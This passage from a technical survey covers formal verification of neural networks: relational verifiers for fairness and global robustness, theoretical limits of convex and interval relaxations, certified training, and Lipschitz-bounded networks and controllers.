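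### Certifying fairness

The two runs in a fairness check differ only in the sensitive attribute, so the input to a first-layer neuron differs by the change in that attribute times that attribute's weight, whatever the other inputs are. A verifier can use this fact if it relaxes the differences between the runs, but not if it bounds each run separately.

Boetius and Leue say that verifying global specifications was infeasible in 2017 but is possible now, citing the fairness certification of Urban, Christakis, Wüstholz and Zhang (2020) and the interleaved encoding. They suggest this may be because trained networks seem to use far fewer combinations of active and inactive neurons than they could, which would keep branch and bound manageable. This explanation is plausible for some networks, but others may not behave the same way.

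Later tools also used copies of the network. CertiFair (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) composes a network with itself to check global fairness. DeepGemini (2023) verifies dependency fairness exactly, and Fukuda and colleagues count it among the exhaustive methods that have trouble scaling.

### RaVeN and SABRE

Relational verifiers since 2024 have combined difference relaxations with bounds on individual runs. RaVeN, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, uses the same two lines as the interleaved encoding, but replaces them with a tighter relaxation when a neuron's state is known in one or both runs. RACoon, from Banerjee and Singh's *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), refines the bounds of several runs together. One of its tests checks whether a single perturbation could fool the network on several images. RACoon was more precise than both baselines for every number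 of images and perturbation size tested, and took less than 25 seconds even on the larger CIFAR-10 network.

SABRE, developed by Fukuda and colleagues, adds branch and bound to RaVeN. It splits on the sign of t, the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs, rather than on whether one neuron is active. If t ≥ 0, the output difference d satisfies 0 ≤ d ≤ t, and if t ≤ 0, it satisfies t ≤ d ≤ 0. Each case gives a triangle that contains exactly the possible pairs (t, d), so the split removes the error that the two lines introduced for that neuron.

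This kind of splitting is not complete, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge. For example, after the split with t ≥ 0, the first neuron in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) may still rise by t while the second falls by t, so the bound stays at 0.2. Both differences now have a known sign, so there are no differences left to split. Only splits on individual neurons would lower the bound to 0.1.

The evaluation covered 817 global-robustness problems. Every branch-and-bound method ran RaVeN first, so the table counts only what each method added to RaVeN's results. The column for individual splitting shows the better result from two versions.

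| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by individual splitting | Left by RaVeN and SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 71 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 125 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 75 |

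On the collision-avoidance networks, RaVeN solved 42 of 230 problems and SABRE another 67, within seven minutes each. Across all five benchmarks, the two solved 319 problems and left 498 (61%) unsolved.

It is unclear how many of those 498 claims are false, because Fukuda and colleagues report neither a count nor the limits on the output difference that the networks had to meet. Any such claim is false if the limit is strict enough. SABRE stops when it finds a genuine counterexample, so it may have solved some problems by disproving the claim. SABRE settled more problems than its rivals, but the results do not show how many true properties remain unproved.

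Individual splitting did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10, mostly when the two inputs had to be very close. At a distance of 1/256, it solved 16 problems and SABRE solved five, but at 3/256 SABRE solved eight and individual splitting four. The error in a relaxed difference shrinks with the distance between the inputs, so SABRE's splits have less error to remove when the inputs are very close. Fukuda and colleagues also found more unstable neurons in the CIFAR-10 network than in the other convolutional ones, which may explain why individual splitting beat SABRE only there.

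The image results are "global" only over a small box around a seed image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the box reached at most 12/256 either side of the seed, and its half-width was only two to four times the permitted distance between the two inputs. For the single neuron at the start of this section, separate triangles on such a box give a bound 1.5 to 2.5 times the true difference. If the input could take any value from 0 to 1, with the neuron's kink in the middle and the two runs 1/256 apart, the bound would be 64.5 times the true difference. The image problems are therefore much closer to local robustness than VHAGaR's problems, which cover every image.

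Even on these small boxes, the number of inputs that could change mattered. In the 45-problem test that gave the earlier counts of unstable neurons, SABRE added 41 solutions to RaVeN's when an eighth of the inputs could change, but 24 when all of them could.

### Does merging the copies make the bounds looser?

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB requires merging copies of a network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that solvers can then no longer share bounds between the copies. They expect the "equal-to" declaration in version 2.0 to make solvers drastically more efficient, but they give no measurements.

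Sharing could save time and improve precision. Over the same domain, both copies of a neuron have the same range, so a solver can compute it once and use it twice, though this does not tighten any bounds. A solver given the correspondence between neurons can also introduce difference variables, which improve the bound from 0.55 to 0.1 in the one-neuron example. The results for interleaved encodings and for VHAGaR suggest that the gain in precision can matter more than the time saved.

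A solver could still make this improvement with a merged file, which contains both sets of weights, by looking for identical layers and working out the pairs itself. That takes extra programming, and it may fail if the merging tool has combined or rearranged layers. Conversely, a solver that accepts an "equal-to" declaration but still bounds each copy separately gets 0.55 from either format. Boetius and Leue similarly say that their own reduction to one network does not remove the need for specialised techniques such as interleaving.

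Version 2.0 also lets users supply the missing relation themselves. Let f and g be the two copies of the one-neuron network, with inputs X and U and outputs Y and V. The upper line for the difference is then a legal assertion:

```
(assert (<= (- V[0] Y[0])
            (* 0.5 (+ (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1))))
```

Every permitted pair of inputs satisfies this inequality, so adding it does not change the answer to the query. But it gives a solver that handles linear constraints the exact bound of 0.1, which immediately rules out a difference above 0.2. For deeper networks, "declare-hidden" allows the same kind of assertion about hidden neurons. A program would have to generate thousands of these assertions, and a false one can exclude a real counterexample and make the query look unsatisfiable.

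Precision is harder to recover when the two networks have different weights, as they do before and after retraining. If one layer computes z = Wy + b and its counterpart computes z′ = W′y′ + b′, then

z′ − z = W′(y′ − y) + (W′ − W)y + (b′ − b).

The middle term depends on y itself, so its range grows with the domain even if both networks receive the same input. An "isomorphic-to" declaration identifies the neurons to pair, but the difference stays small only if the weights have changed little.

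## Would tighter relaxations remove the limit?

Verifiers split large regions because one pass gives a loose bound, so a tighter relaxation might avoid much of the splitting. For max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Researchers have used experiments and proofs to study how much better relaxations could narrow such gaps.

### How loose is the best triangle bound?

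CROWN takes shortcuts that make its bounds looser than the triangle relaxation allows. Salman and colleagues avoided these shortcuts by solving the full linear program for the range of every neuron and then for the output. No method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of its own input alone can give tighter bounds. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

The table gives bounds on the robust error of three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted change. Attacks give a lower bound, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound. The fast method keeps one upper and one lower line per neuron, as CROWN does.

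| Training | Largest pixel change | Lower bound from attacks | Exact MILP solver, one-hour limit | Upper bound, best triangle method | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provability | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best triangle method lowered the upper bound by about ten percentage points, to 61.6%. The exact solver showed that the true figure was at most 34.4%, so at least 27 points of the remaining bound came from looseness. In a separate test on ten MNIST images, Salman and colleagues found that, for networks not trained for provability, the smallest change that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times the size of the largest change they could prove harmless.

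Some verifiers work on the dual problem, which replaces each layer's equations with penalties for violating them and then optimises the penalties. Salman and colleagues proved that this approach has the same limit, which they called a convex relaxation barrier.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The barrier applies only to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of one number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) instead relaxes each neuron as a function of all the values that feed into it.

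The maximum of two numbers shows what this gains. Let y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The tightest convex relaxation in terms of x₁ and x₂ has two upper bounds:

y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂.

The top edge of the triangle, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of these two bounds. At the corner (1, 1) they are 1 and 0, so the average allows y to be 0.5 when it is actually 0. The second bound limits the output x₂ + y to at most x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1, which is exact. One pass therefore proves that the maximum is at most 1, a claim with no slack that halving boxes never proves.

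A neuron with many inputs can need a very large number of such inequalities. By Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' formula, there can be up to 1,260 for ten inputs and about 1.8 million for twenty. But a verifier does not have to list them all, because the time it takes to find the most useful one at a given point is proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast propagation method that used these inequalities outperformed the best possible triangle method.

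The method is still somewhat loose in later layers because it assumes that a neuron's inputs can take any combination of values within their separate ranges. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call it a single-neuron relaxation, but later theoretical work classifies similar relaxations as multi-neuron because their inequalities involve several neurons' values.

### Three points that interval arithmetic cannot handle

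Experiments cannot rule out that a differently built network would have exact bounds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that, even in a very simple case, no network has exact bounds under interval arithmetic.

Three points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, labeled negative, positive and negative. The network's output should have the correct sign within every radius below 1 of each point. Some ReLU networks meet this requirement, but for every ReLU network there is a radius below 1 at which interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

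The proof is by contradiction. If interval arithmetic could prove the requirement, the output would change sign at −1 and at 1, so it would be zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that when a network has the same value at both ends of an interval, interval arithmetic includes that value in its result for some interval strictly inside. Here the value is zero, so for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 the method cannot prove that the output is positive.

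For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, so its minimum on [−ε, ε] is 1 − ε. Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal ε at once and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, which proves that the output is positive around 0 only for radii below one half. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs from above by (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2, which add up to ε and give the exact minimum. A single pass of CROWN therefore proves the requirement for all three points at every radius below 1.

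The three-point theorem depends on the slack shrinking to zero as the radius approaches 1, but a second result by Mirman and colleagues, for networks with one hidden layer, holds at a fixed radius α. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval arithmetic cannot prove any such network robust at radius α once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points for a radius of one half. Yet for any number of points, there are one-hidden-layer networks that are robust at every radius below 1.

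### Why does the triangle fail on the maximum?

For functions of a single input, the triangle is quite powerful. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a ReLU network that the triangle bounds exactly on every interval. With two inputs, even the maximum has no such network. Their proof has three steps:

1. A finite network has finitely many creases, so some point on the line x₁ = x₂ has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either changes state exactly on that line or does not change state at all.
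2. Inside this neighbourhood, the whole network can be replaced by a linear function plus a single ReLU of x₁ − x₂, without making the triangle's bounds any looser.
3. The only function of this form that computes the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose upper bound is too high.

On a square of half-width r centred on the diagonal, that last bound is too high by r, and the original network's bound must be at least as loose there. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, and a network with many creases may have only tiny neighbourhoods. The theorem rules out a network with zero error on every box, but the error could still be too small to matter for a property with some slack.

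Relaxing the neuron together with its inputs avoids the problem for two numbers. The tightest concave upper bound on a function over a box has the same highest value as the function, so this relaxation gives the exact maximum on every box.

### Interval bounds can be almost exact

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the domain. More precise relaxations, such as CROWN, can therefore be at least as accurate on suitably built networks.

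How a network writes a function matters because interval arithmetic can give different bounds for the same function. Consider a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives the bounds [−1, 2] for the first and the exact bounds [0, 1] for the second. The outer ReLU in the second cuts off impossible negative values before they affect anything else.

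Baader, Mirman and Vechev use such clipping throughout their construction. They cut the function's range into slices of height δ/2, approximate each slice with a sum of small bumps on a grid, and clip the sum to keep the slice's computed value within its permitted range. For any box, most slices are fully on or fully off, and the interval calculation is exact for them. At most two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum are uncertain, so each bound is off by at most δ.

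The grid must be fine enough that the function changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring points. For the maximum with δ = 0.1, this requires 20 cells along each side of the domain, or 400 cells for two inputs and about 10 trillion for ten. The network thus contains much of the subdivision that a verifier would otherwise do by splitting. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to many other activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, but its construction also grows exponentially.

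This result is compatible with the three-point theorem. For a fixed radius of 0.99, interval arithmetic could prove all three signs for a network built to approximate 1 − |x| closely enough. The proof would fail for the same network at some larger radius below 1. Neither theorem directly helps a user who already has a trained network, because the positive theorem concerns a different network that approximates the same function.

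### The universal convex barrier

A verifier could relax a whole layer at once instead of one neuron at a time. The tightest convex relaxation of a layer is the convex hull of all its input-output pairs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even computing this hull for every layer can give a result that is wrong by any amount.

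Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The output is the distance from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1), measured along the axes.

The first layer cannot output (1, 1). If both neurons are active, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is active, it can reach 2 while the other is 0. The reachable points therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest distance from this set to (1, 1) is 1, so the network's true minimum is 1.

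The convex hull contains every point on the line between the tips of the spikes. The midpoint of that line is (1, 1), where the output is 0, so the relaxed minimum is at most 0.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First-layer output (u₁, u₂) | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 0), halfway between them | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| No input | (1, 1), which the hull allows | 0 |

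Once the hull wrongly includes (1, 1), later layers cannot remove it. A layer-by-layer relaxation links only neighbouring layers, and each layer's constraints must allow every point in the previous layer's relaxation.

Multiplying the final weights by T makes the error at least T. This increases the true outputs too, but Mao and colleagues also construct networks whose relaxed output range is wider than the true range by any chosen factor.

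By contrast, the hull is exact for max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. The first layer's outputs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂, can be any two non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. These pairs fill a triangle, which is convex, so the hull adds no unreachable points. Mao and colleagues prove that layer-by-layer hulls give exact bounds whenever the reachable set is convex after every layer.

A relaxation that covers the first layer and the rest of the example together would exclude (1, 1), and a relaxation that covers an entire network jointly is always exact. But Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

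A relaxation that jointly covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% does not remove the limit. Mao and colleagues prove this by inserting dummy layers, which pass their values on unchanged, between the first and second parts of the network until no group of jointly relaxed layers reaches from one part to the other. Their example has five layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. For a relaxation that covers 90% of the layers jointly, their formula adds 55 dummy layers to make 60. The relaxation then covers 54 consecutive layers at a time, fewer than the 55 dummy layers between the two parts.

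A practical verifier could delete the layers that do nothing, so this network would not be hard to verify. The example still shows that no fixed relaxation of this kind is exact on every network. Mao and colleagues extend the theorem to sigmoid and tanh networks with a different construction. They also formalised all their results and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

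The barrier applies to every input region with more than one point, however small. For each such region, some network has a large error, but the theorem does not explain why bounds for a given trained network loosen as the input region grows.

### Can rewriting the network make the bounds exact?

Mao and colleagues also show that a network can be rewritten so that the layer-by-layer hull bounds it exactly on a chosen region. If the true minimum and maximum there are m and n, the rewritten network passes the original output y through

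m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

The clip returns y unchanged when y is between m and n, so the two networks agree on the region. It cuts any impossible values that the relaxation allowed back to the true range. The method is not a practical verifier, because writing the clip requires the exact minimum and maximum that the verifier was supposed to find.

Mao and colleagues present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, because Baader and colleagues proved that no network for the maximum is exact under the triangle. But that theorem requires exact bounds on every box, while the rewriting works for one chosen region. On a single region, even interval arithmetic is exact with a slightly different clip:

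n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

For max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, m = 0 and n = 1, and interval arithmetic starts with y in [0, 2]. The inner ReLU leaves that range unchanged, subtracting it from 1 gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU gives [0, 1]. The final subtraction gives [0, 1] again, which is the true range. Rewriting for a single region therefore does not separate the two kinds of relaxation.

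A developer who only needs the output to stay at or below 1.1 can add a clip at 1.1 without knowing the true maximum. The limit then holds by construction, but the clipped network gives a different output wherever the original exceeded 1.1.

### Would better relaxations need fewer pieces?

A relaxation that is sometimes inexact can still reduce splitting. Mao and colleagues compare how many subproblems branch and bound needs to get exact bounds with a single-neuron relaxation and with the layer-by-layer hull. Their procedure finishes a subproblem under the single-neuron relaxation only when every neuron in it is stable, whereas under the hull it can finish once the reachable set is convex after every layer, even if some neurons are still unstable. In the worst case over all splitting orders, the hull never needs more subproblems and sometimes needs far fewer.

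Their example computes the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one at a time. The hull is exact without any splitting, while the single-neuron procedure ends with 2ᵈ⁻¹ subproblems, or 32,768 for sixteen numbers.

The difference is smaller if the verifier chooses its splits well. As with the earlier pairwise comparisons, a verifier that works backwards from the output needs only 16 subproblems, provided it stops as soon as the output bound is exact.

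The comparison counts subproblems, not the time spent on each one. Mao and colleagues note that multi-neuron relaxations require much more computation to solve, and leave a practical algorithm to future work. For the maximum, the number of constraints grows only in proportion to d, so they conclude that the hull would be exponentially faster than branch and bound with DeepPoly. The theorem does not guarantee such a speedup for general networks.

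### Unprovable or unaffordable?

The impossibility theorems concern relaxations used without splitting. Given enough time, branch and bound can prove every true property of a ReLU network on a bounded region if linear comparisons define the property, because it can fix the state of every unstable neuron. Such a property is "unprovable" only in the sense that proving it would take too much computation. The universal barrier's example has only two inputs and six ReLUs, so a complete verifier could handle it easily.

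Exact solvers avoid looseness in the final answer, but they can run out of time. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, a MILP solver with a one-hour limit left about 18% of test images undecided for the network trained on attacked images. For the ordinarily trained network, it left 28% undecided when pixels could change by 0.03 and 41% when they could change by 0.05. Each of these networks has only 200 hidden neurons.

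There are also theoretical reasons to expect that no method is fast on every network. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues study how hard it is to estimate a network's smallest and largest possible outputs to within δ when its inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. The task is trivial if δ is at least one half, but for any smaller δ it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

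The connection comes from building the formula out of neurons. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − X computes "not X". A step function returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so applying it to X + Y − 1.5 computes "X and Y", and applying it to X + Y − 0.5 computes "X or Y". A network built from these parts can output 1 if some assignment makes the formula true, and always outputs 0 if none does. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues approximate the steps with ordinary activation functions and extend the argument to inputs between 0 and 1.

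An estimate of the maximum that is off by less than 0.5 is enough to tell these two cases apart. A claim such as "the output is at most 0.5" can therefore be hard to decide even when its slack is close to 0.5, half the output range. The result applies to every verification method, including exact solvers and branch and bound. It also implies that no efficient procedure can build the almost exact networks described above for every function, assuming the standard conjectures about these complexity classes hold.

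These are worst-case results about networks built to encode difficult logic problems, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Salman and colleagues tested two networks with the same architecture and the same pixel change of 0.1. The exact solver left many images undecided for the network trained on attacked images, but settled every image for the network trained for provability.

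## Can a network be trained so that the property becomes provable?

Training alone made one of Salman and colleagues' two networks easier to verify than the other. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares pairs of image classifiers that share a seven-layer architecture but were trained differently. In each pair, the teacher network learned from attacked images, while the student network learned partly from the teacher and partly from the bounds that a verifier computes.

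On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the teacher classified 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the student 70.7%. De Palma then ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes for each. It proved the student robust on 64.4% of them and the teacher on 1.2%. The teacher may well be robust on most of the images where the attacks failed, but the verifier could prove hardly any of that robustness in the time allowed. The student is less accurate on unaltered images, classifying 81.6% correctly compared with the teacher's 88.2%.

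### Training on the verifier's bound

A network can contain weights that don't affect its output but loosen the bounds a verifier computes. Suppose two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ always have the same value, and the output includes the term a(h₁ − h₂). The term is zero whatever the weight a is, so a has no effect on the ordinary training loss. But if each neuron ranges over an interval of half-width r, interval arithmetic gives the term a range of −2|a|r to 2|a|r. Training with a loss that includes this bound drives a towards zero, which makes the network easier to verify without changing what it computes.

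Certified training minimises a loss of this kind. For an image with correct class y, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σᵢ≠ᵧ exp(fᵢ(x) − fᵧ(x))),

where fᵢ(x) is the score for class i. Let mᵢ be the verifier's lower bound on fᵧ − fᵢ over the box around the image. Certified training replaces each score difference with its worst case:

log(1 + Σᵢ≠ᵧ exp(−mᵢ)).

The certified loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss at any point of the box. Suppose the correct class leads its two rivals by 2 and 3 on the unaltered image, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.17. If the lower bounds on these leads over the box are −1 and 0.5, the certified loss is 1.46. Gradient descent can reduce the certified loss by widening the true margins or by tightening the bounds. Once it falls below log 2, about 0.69, every mᵢ must be positive, so the verifier has proved the property for that image.

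### Why do loose bounds train better?

The loosest bounding method often makes the best training loss, even though tighter bounds give a closer estimate of the worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several bounding methods, then verified each resulting network with the method used to train it, for pixel changes of up to 0.3. The tightness scores in the table come from an ordinarily trained network, and higher scores mean tighter bounds.

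| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Images proved robust after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for unstable neurons, exact equations elsewhere | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Two parallel lines per unstable neuron (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter method would do at least as well as a looser one. When a tighter method does worse in practice, the problem must therefore lie in gradient descent, and they identify two causes.

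Some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. When w is just below zero, CROWN's lower line for the neuron has slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is just above zero, the line has slope 1, and the bound is w, which is close to 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump. In a large network, a jump like this can happen at any unstable neuron.

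The other cause, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity, is that tighter bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way. The upper line for a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits on the neuron's input and depend on earlier weights. Substituting such ratios through several layers produces ratios of polynomials. For three affine layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree of CROWN's bounds in the size of a step in the first layer's weights, whereas interval bounds are piecewise linear in the same step. More complicated functions have more local optima in which gradient descent can get stuck.

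Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps separately from tightness. When they widened every interval by 1 on each side, training gave 80.0% certified accuracy. In another version, the widening varied between 0 and 1 and jumped as the weights changed, so the bounds were always at least as tight. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with occasional jumps but fell to 57.0% with very frequent ones. Tightness still matters, because widening the intervals by 5 reduced certified accuracy to 13.4% even without jumps. The experiments don't establish how much each factor contributes in a particular network. On one network for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the CROWN variant with interval bounds slightly outperformed plain intervals.

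### What accuracy does certified training reach now?

Interval training shrinks the network's weights so strongly that it also classifies ordinary images less well. Most leading methods therefore mix two losses,

(1 − α) × loss on attacked images + α × certified loss,

and leave more of the proof to branch and bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list published results for one such method on CIFAR-10. Bound propagation alone proved 51.4% of the test images robust, and complete verification raised this to 63.2%.

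The newest methods also use a teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train the student so that its answers on attacked images match the teacher's answers on unaltered ones. They add a certified loss from interval bounds, with a weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 in their tests on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The table compares their method, AD-CERT, with interval training and their teachers. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

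| Dataset and largest pixel change | Teacher, standard | Intervals, standard | Intervals, certified | AD-CERT, standard | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.5% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 67.5% | 56.0% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 26.8% | 19.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

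Certified accuracy has improved greatly over interval training for small pixel changes, but hardly at all for changes of 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues reach the same conclusion after retuning the older methods. Retuned interval training reached 51.0% standard and 35.4% certified accuracy at 8/255.

Retuning also changed the ranking on Tiny ImageNet, where a method without a teacher reached 39.8% standard accuracy and 30.7% certified accuracy, the latter higher than AD-CERT's. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and showed on CIFAR-10 that doing so inflates the results. Differences of a percentage point or two between methods may therefore reflect tuning.

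All these figures are for local properties around test images. The best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is SortNet's 40.4%. SortNet's architecture limits how fast its output can change anywhere in the input domain, and architectures of this kind can also guarantee global properties.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower any neuron's value, so it can never lower the output. The monotonicity claim that took two linked runs to state in VNN-LIB can then be checked without a verifier, by looking at the signs of the weights.

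Monotonicity also makes other global properties easy to prove. Baader and colleagues point out that bounding a monotone function over a box is trivial because its minimum and maximum lie at two known corners. For max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, evaluating the function at (1, 1) proves that the output is at most 1. CROWN could not prove this bound, however many times the boxes were halved.

A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is monotone, but it cannot compute some monotone functions, such as max(x₁, x₂). Raising x₁ adds at least as much to the network's output when x₂ is high as when it is low, because a ReLU passes on more of an increase once its input is positive. However, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the maximum when x₂ = 0 and nothing when x₂ = 1. A designer can solve this by adding units that output the largest or smallest of their inputs, which are also monotone. But no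 monotone network can give the right answer everywhere if that answer sometimes falls as an input rises.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to guarantee a global property is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. For Euclidean distance, a simple upper bound on K is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so they contribute a factor of 1. The bound does not depend on an input region, so it is no looser on the whole domain than on a small box.

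In an ordinary network, the Lipschitz bound obtained by multiplying the layers' spectral norms can be very loose at every input. For the network that computes max(x₁, x₂), the spectral norms are 1.62 and 1.41, so the bound is 2.29, while the true constant is 1. Each further round of pairwise comparison multiplies the bound by 2.29, so it reaches 27 for sixteen numbers, although the true constant is still 1.

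Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train networks to keep this bound small. They add an output class that means "not certified", with the score

max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε,

where j is the class with the highest score, yᵢ is the score for class i, and Kᵢ is the Lipschitz bound for that score. If class j still wins, no rival can overtake it within a distance ε. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and each Lipschitz bound is 2. With ε = 0.3, the extra class scores 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2 and the network gives its answer. With ε = 0.6 the extra class scores 5.4, so the network abstains.

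This local guarantee implies a global one. Suppose the network answers on two inputs that are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so the underlying classifier must give all three inputs the same class, and the two answers agree. The argument covers every pair of inputs, including meaningless noise, and involves no splitting. It proves the version of global robustness that Boetius and Leue formalise with an extra class.

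A network could satisfy this property by always abstaining, so the proof is only useful if the network also answers correctly on real inputs. During training, abstaining counts as a wrong answer, which encourages small Lipschitz bounds. Leino and colleagues report that on MNIST, with a Euclidean distance of 1.58, their network gave a correct and certified answer on 63% of test images. They also prove that if a classifier can certify a finite set of points using separate local constants, another classifier can certify all of them using a single constant for the whole domain. They acknowledge that training may not find that classifier.

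Certifying an answer takes a single forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so the method can work on networks far larger than VHAGaR could handle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The networks' weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they preserve the length of every vector, so multiplying the layers' norms no longer inflates the bound. Certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1 was up to 8% higher than for earlier Lipschitz-bounded models.

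*LiST* (2026) notes that fixing the constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing margins large enough to certify.

### Training a controller with the verifier in the loop

Neural controllers usually have few inputs, so a verifier has some chance of covering a large region of states. Their developers often want to prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, as in the quadrotor tasks. Let next(x) be the state that follows x after one step under the controller. Formally, V is a continuous function that is zero at the target and satisfies, for every other state x in a region R,

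V(x) > 0 and V(next(x)) < V(x).

The developer also chooses a level ρ for which all states with V(x) ≤ ρ lie inside R. A system that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V only falls.

A system with one state variable shows how training uses counterexamples. Let next(x) = 1.5x + u, where the controller can choose any push u between −1 and 1. Without a push, the state moves away from zero. Suppose V(x) = |x| and the controller pushes by −kx, up to the limit. If training starts at k = 0.4, the next state is 1.1x, and a search finds a violation such as x = 0.5, where V rises to 0.55. The training program adds this state to its data and penalises any rise in V there, which increases k. Once k exceeds 0.5, V falls at that state, so it is no longer a counterexample.

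At k = 1, V falls at every state between −2 and 2 except the target, so the developer can certify any smaller interval around zero. At x = 2, even the full push only holds the state in place, so no controller with this limit could extend the region. A verifier may fail to prove the property on a larger region because the property is false there.

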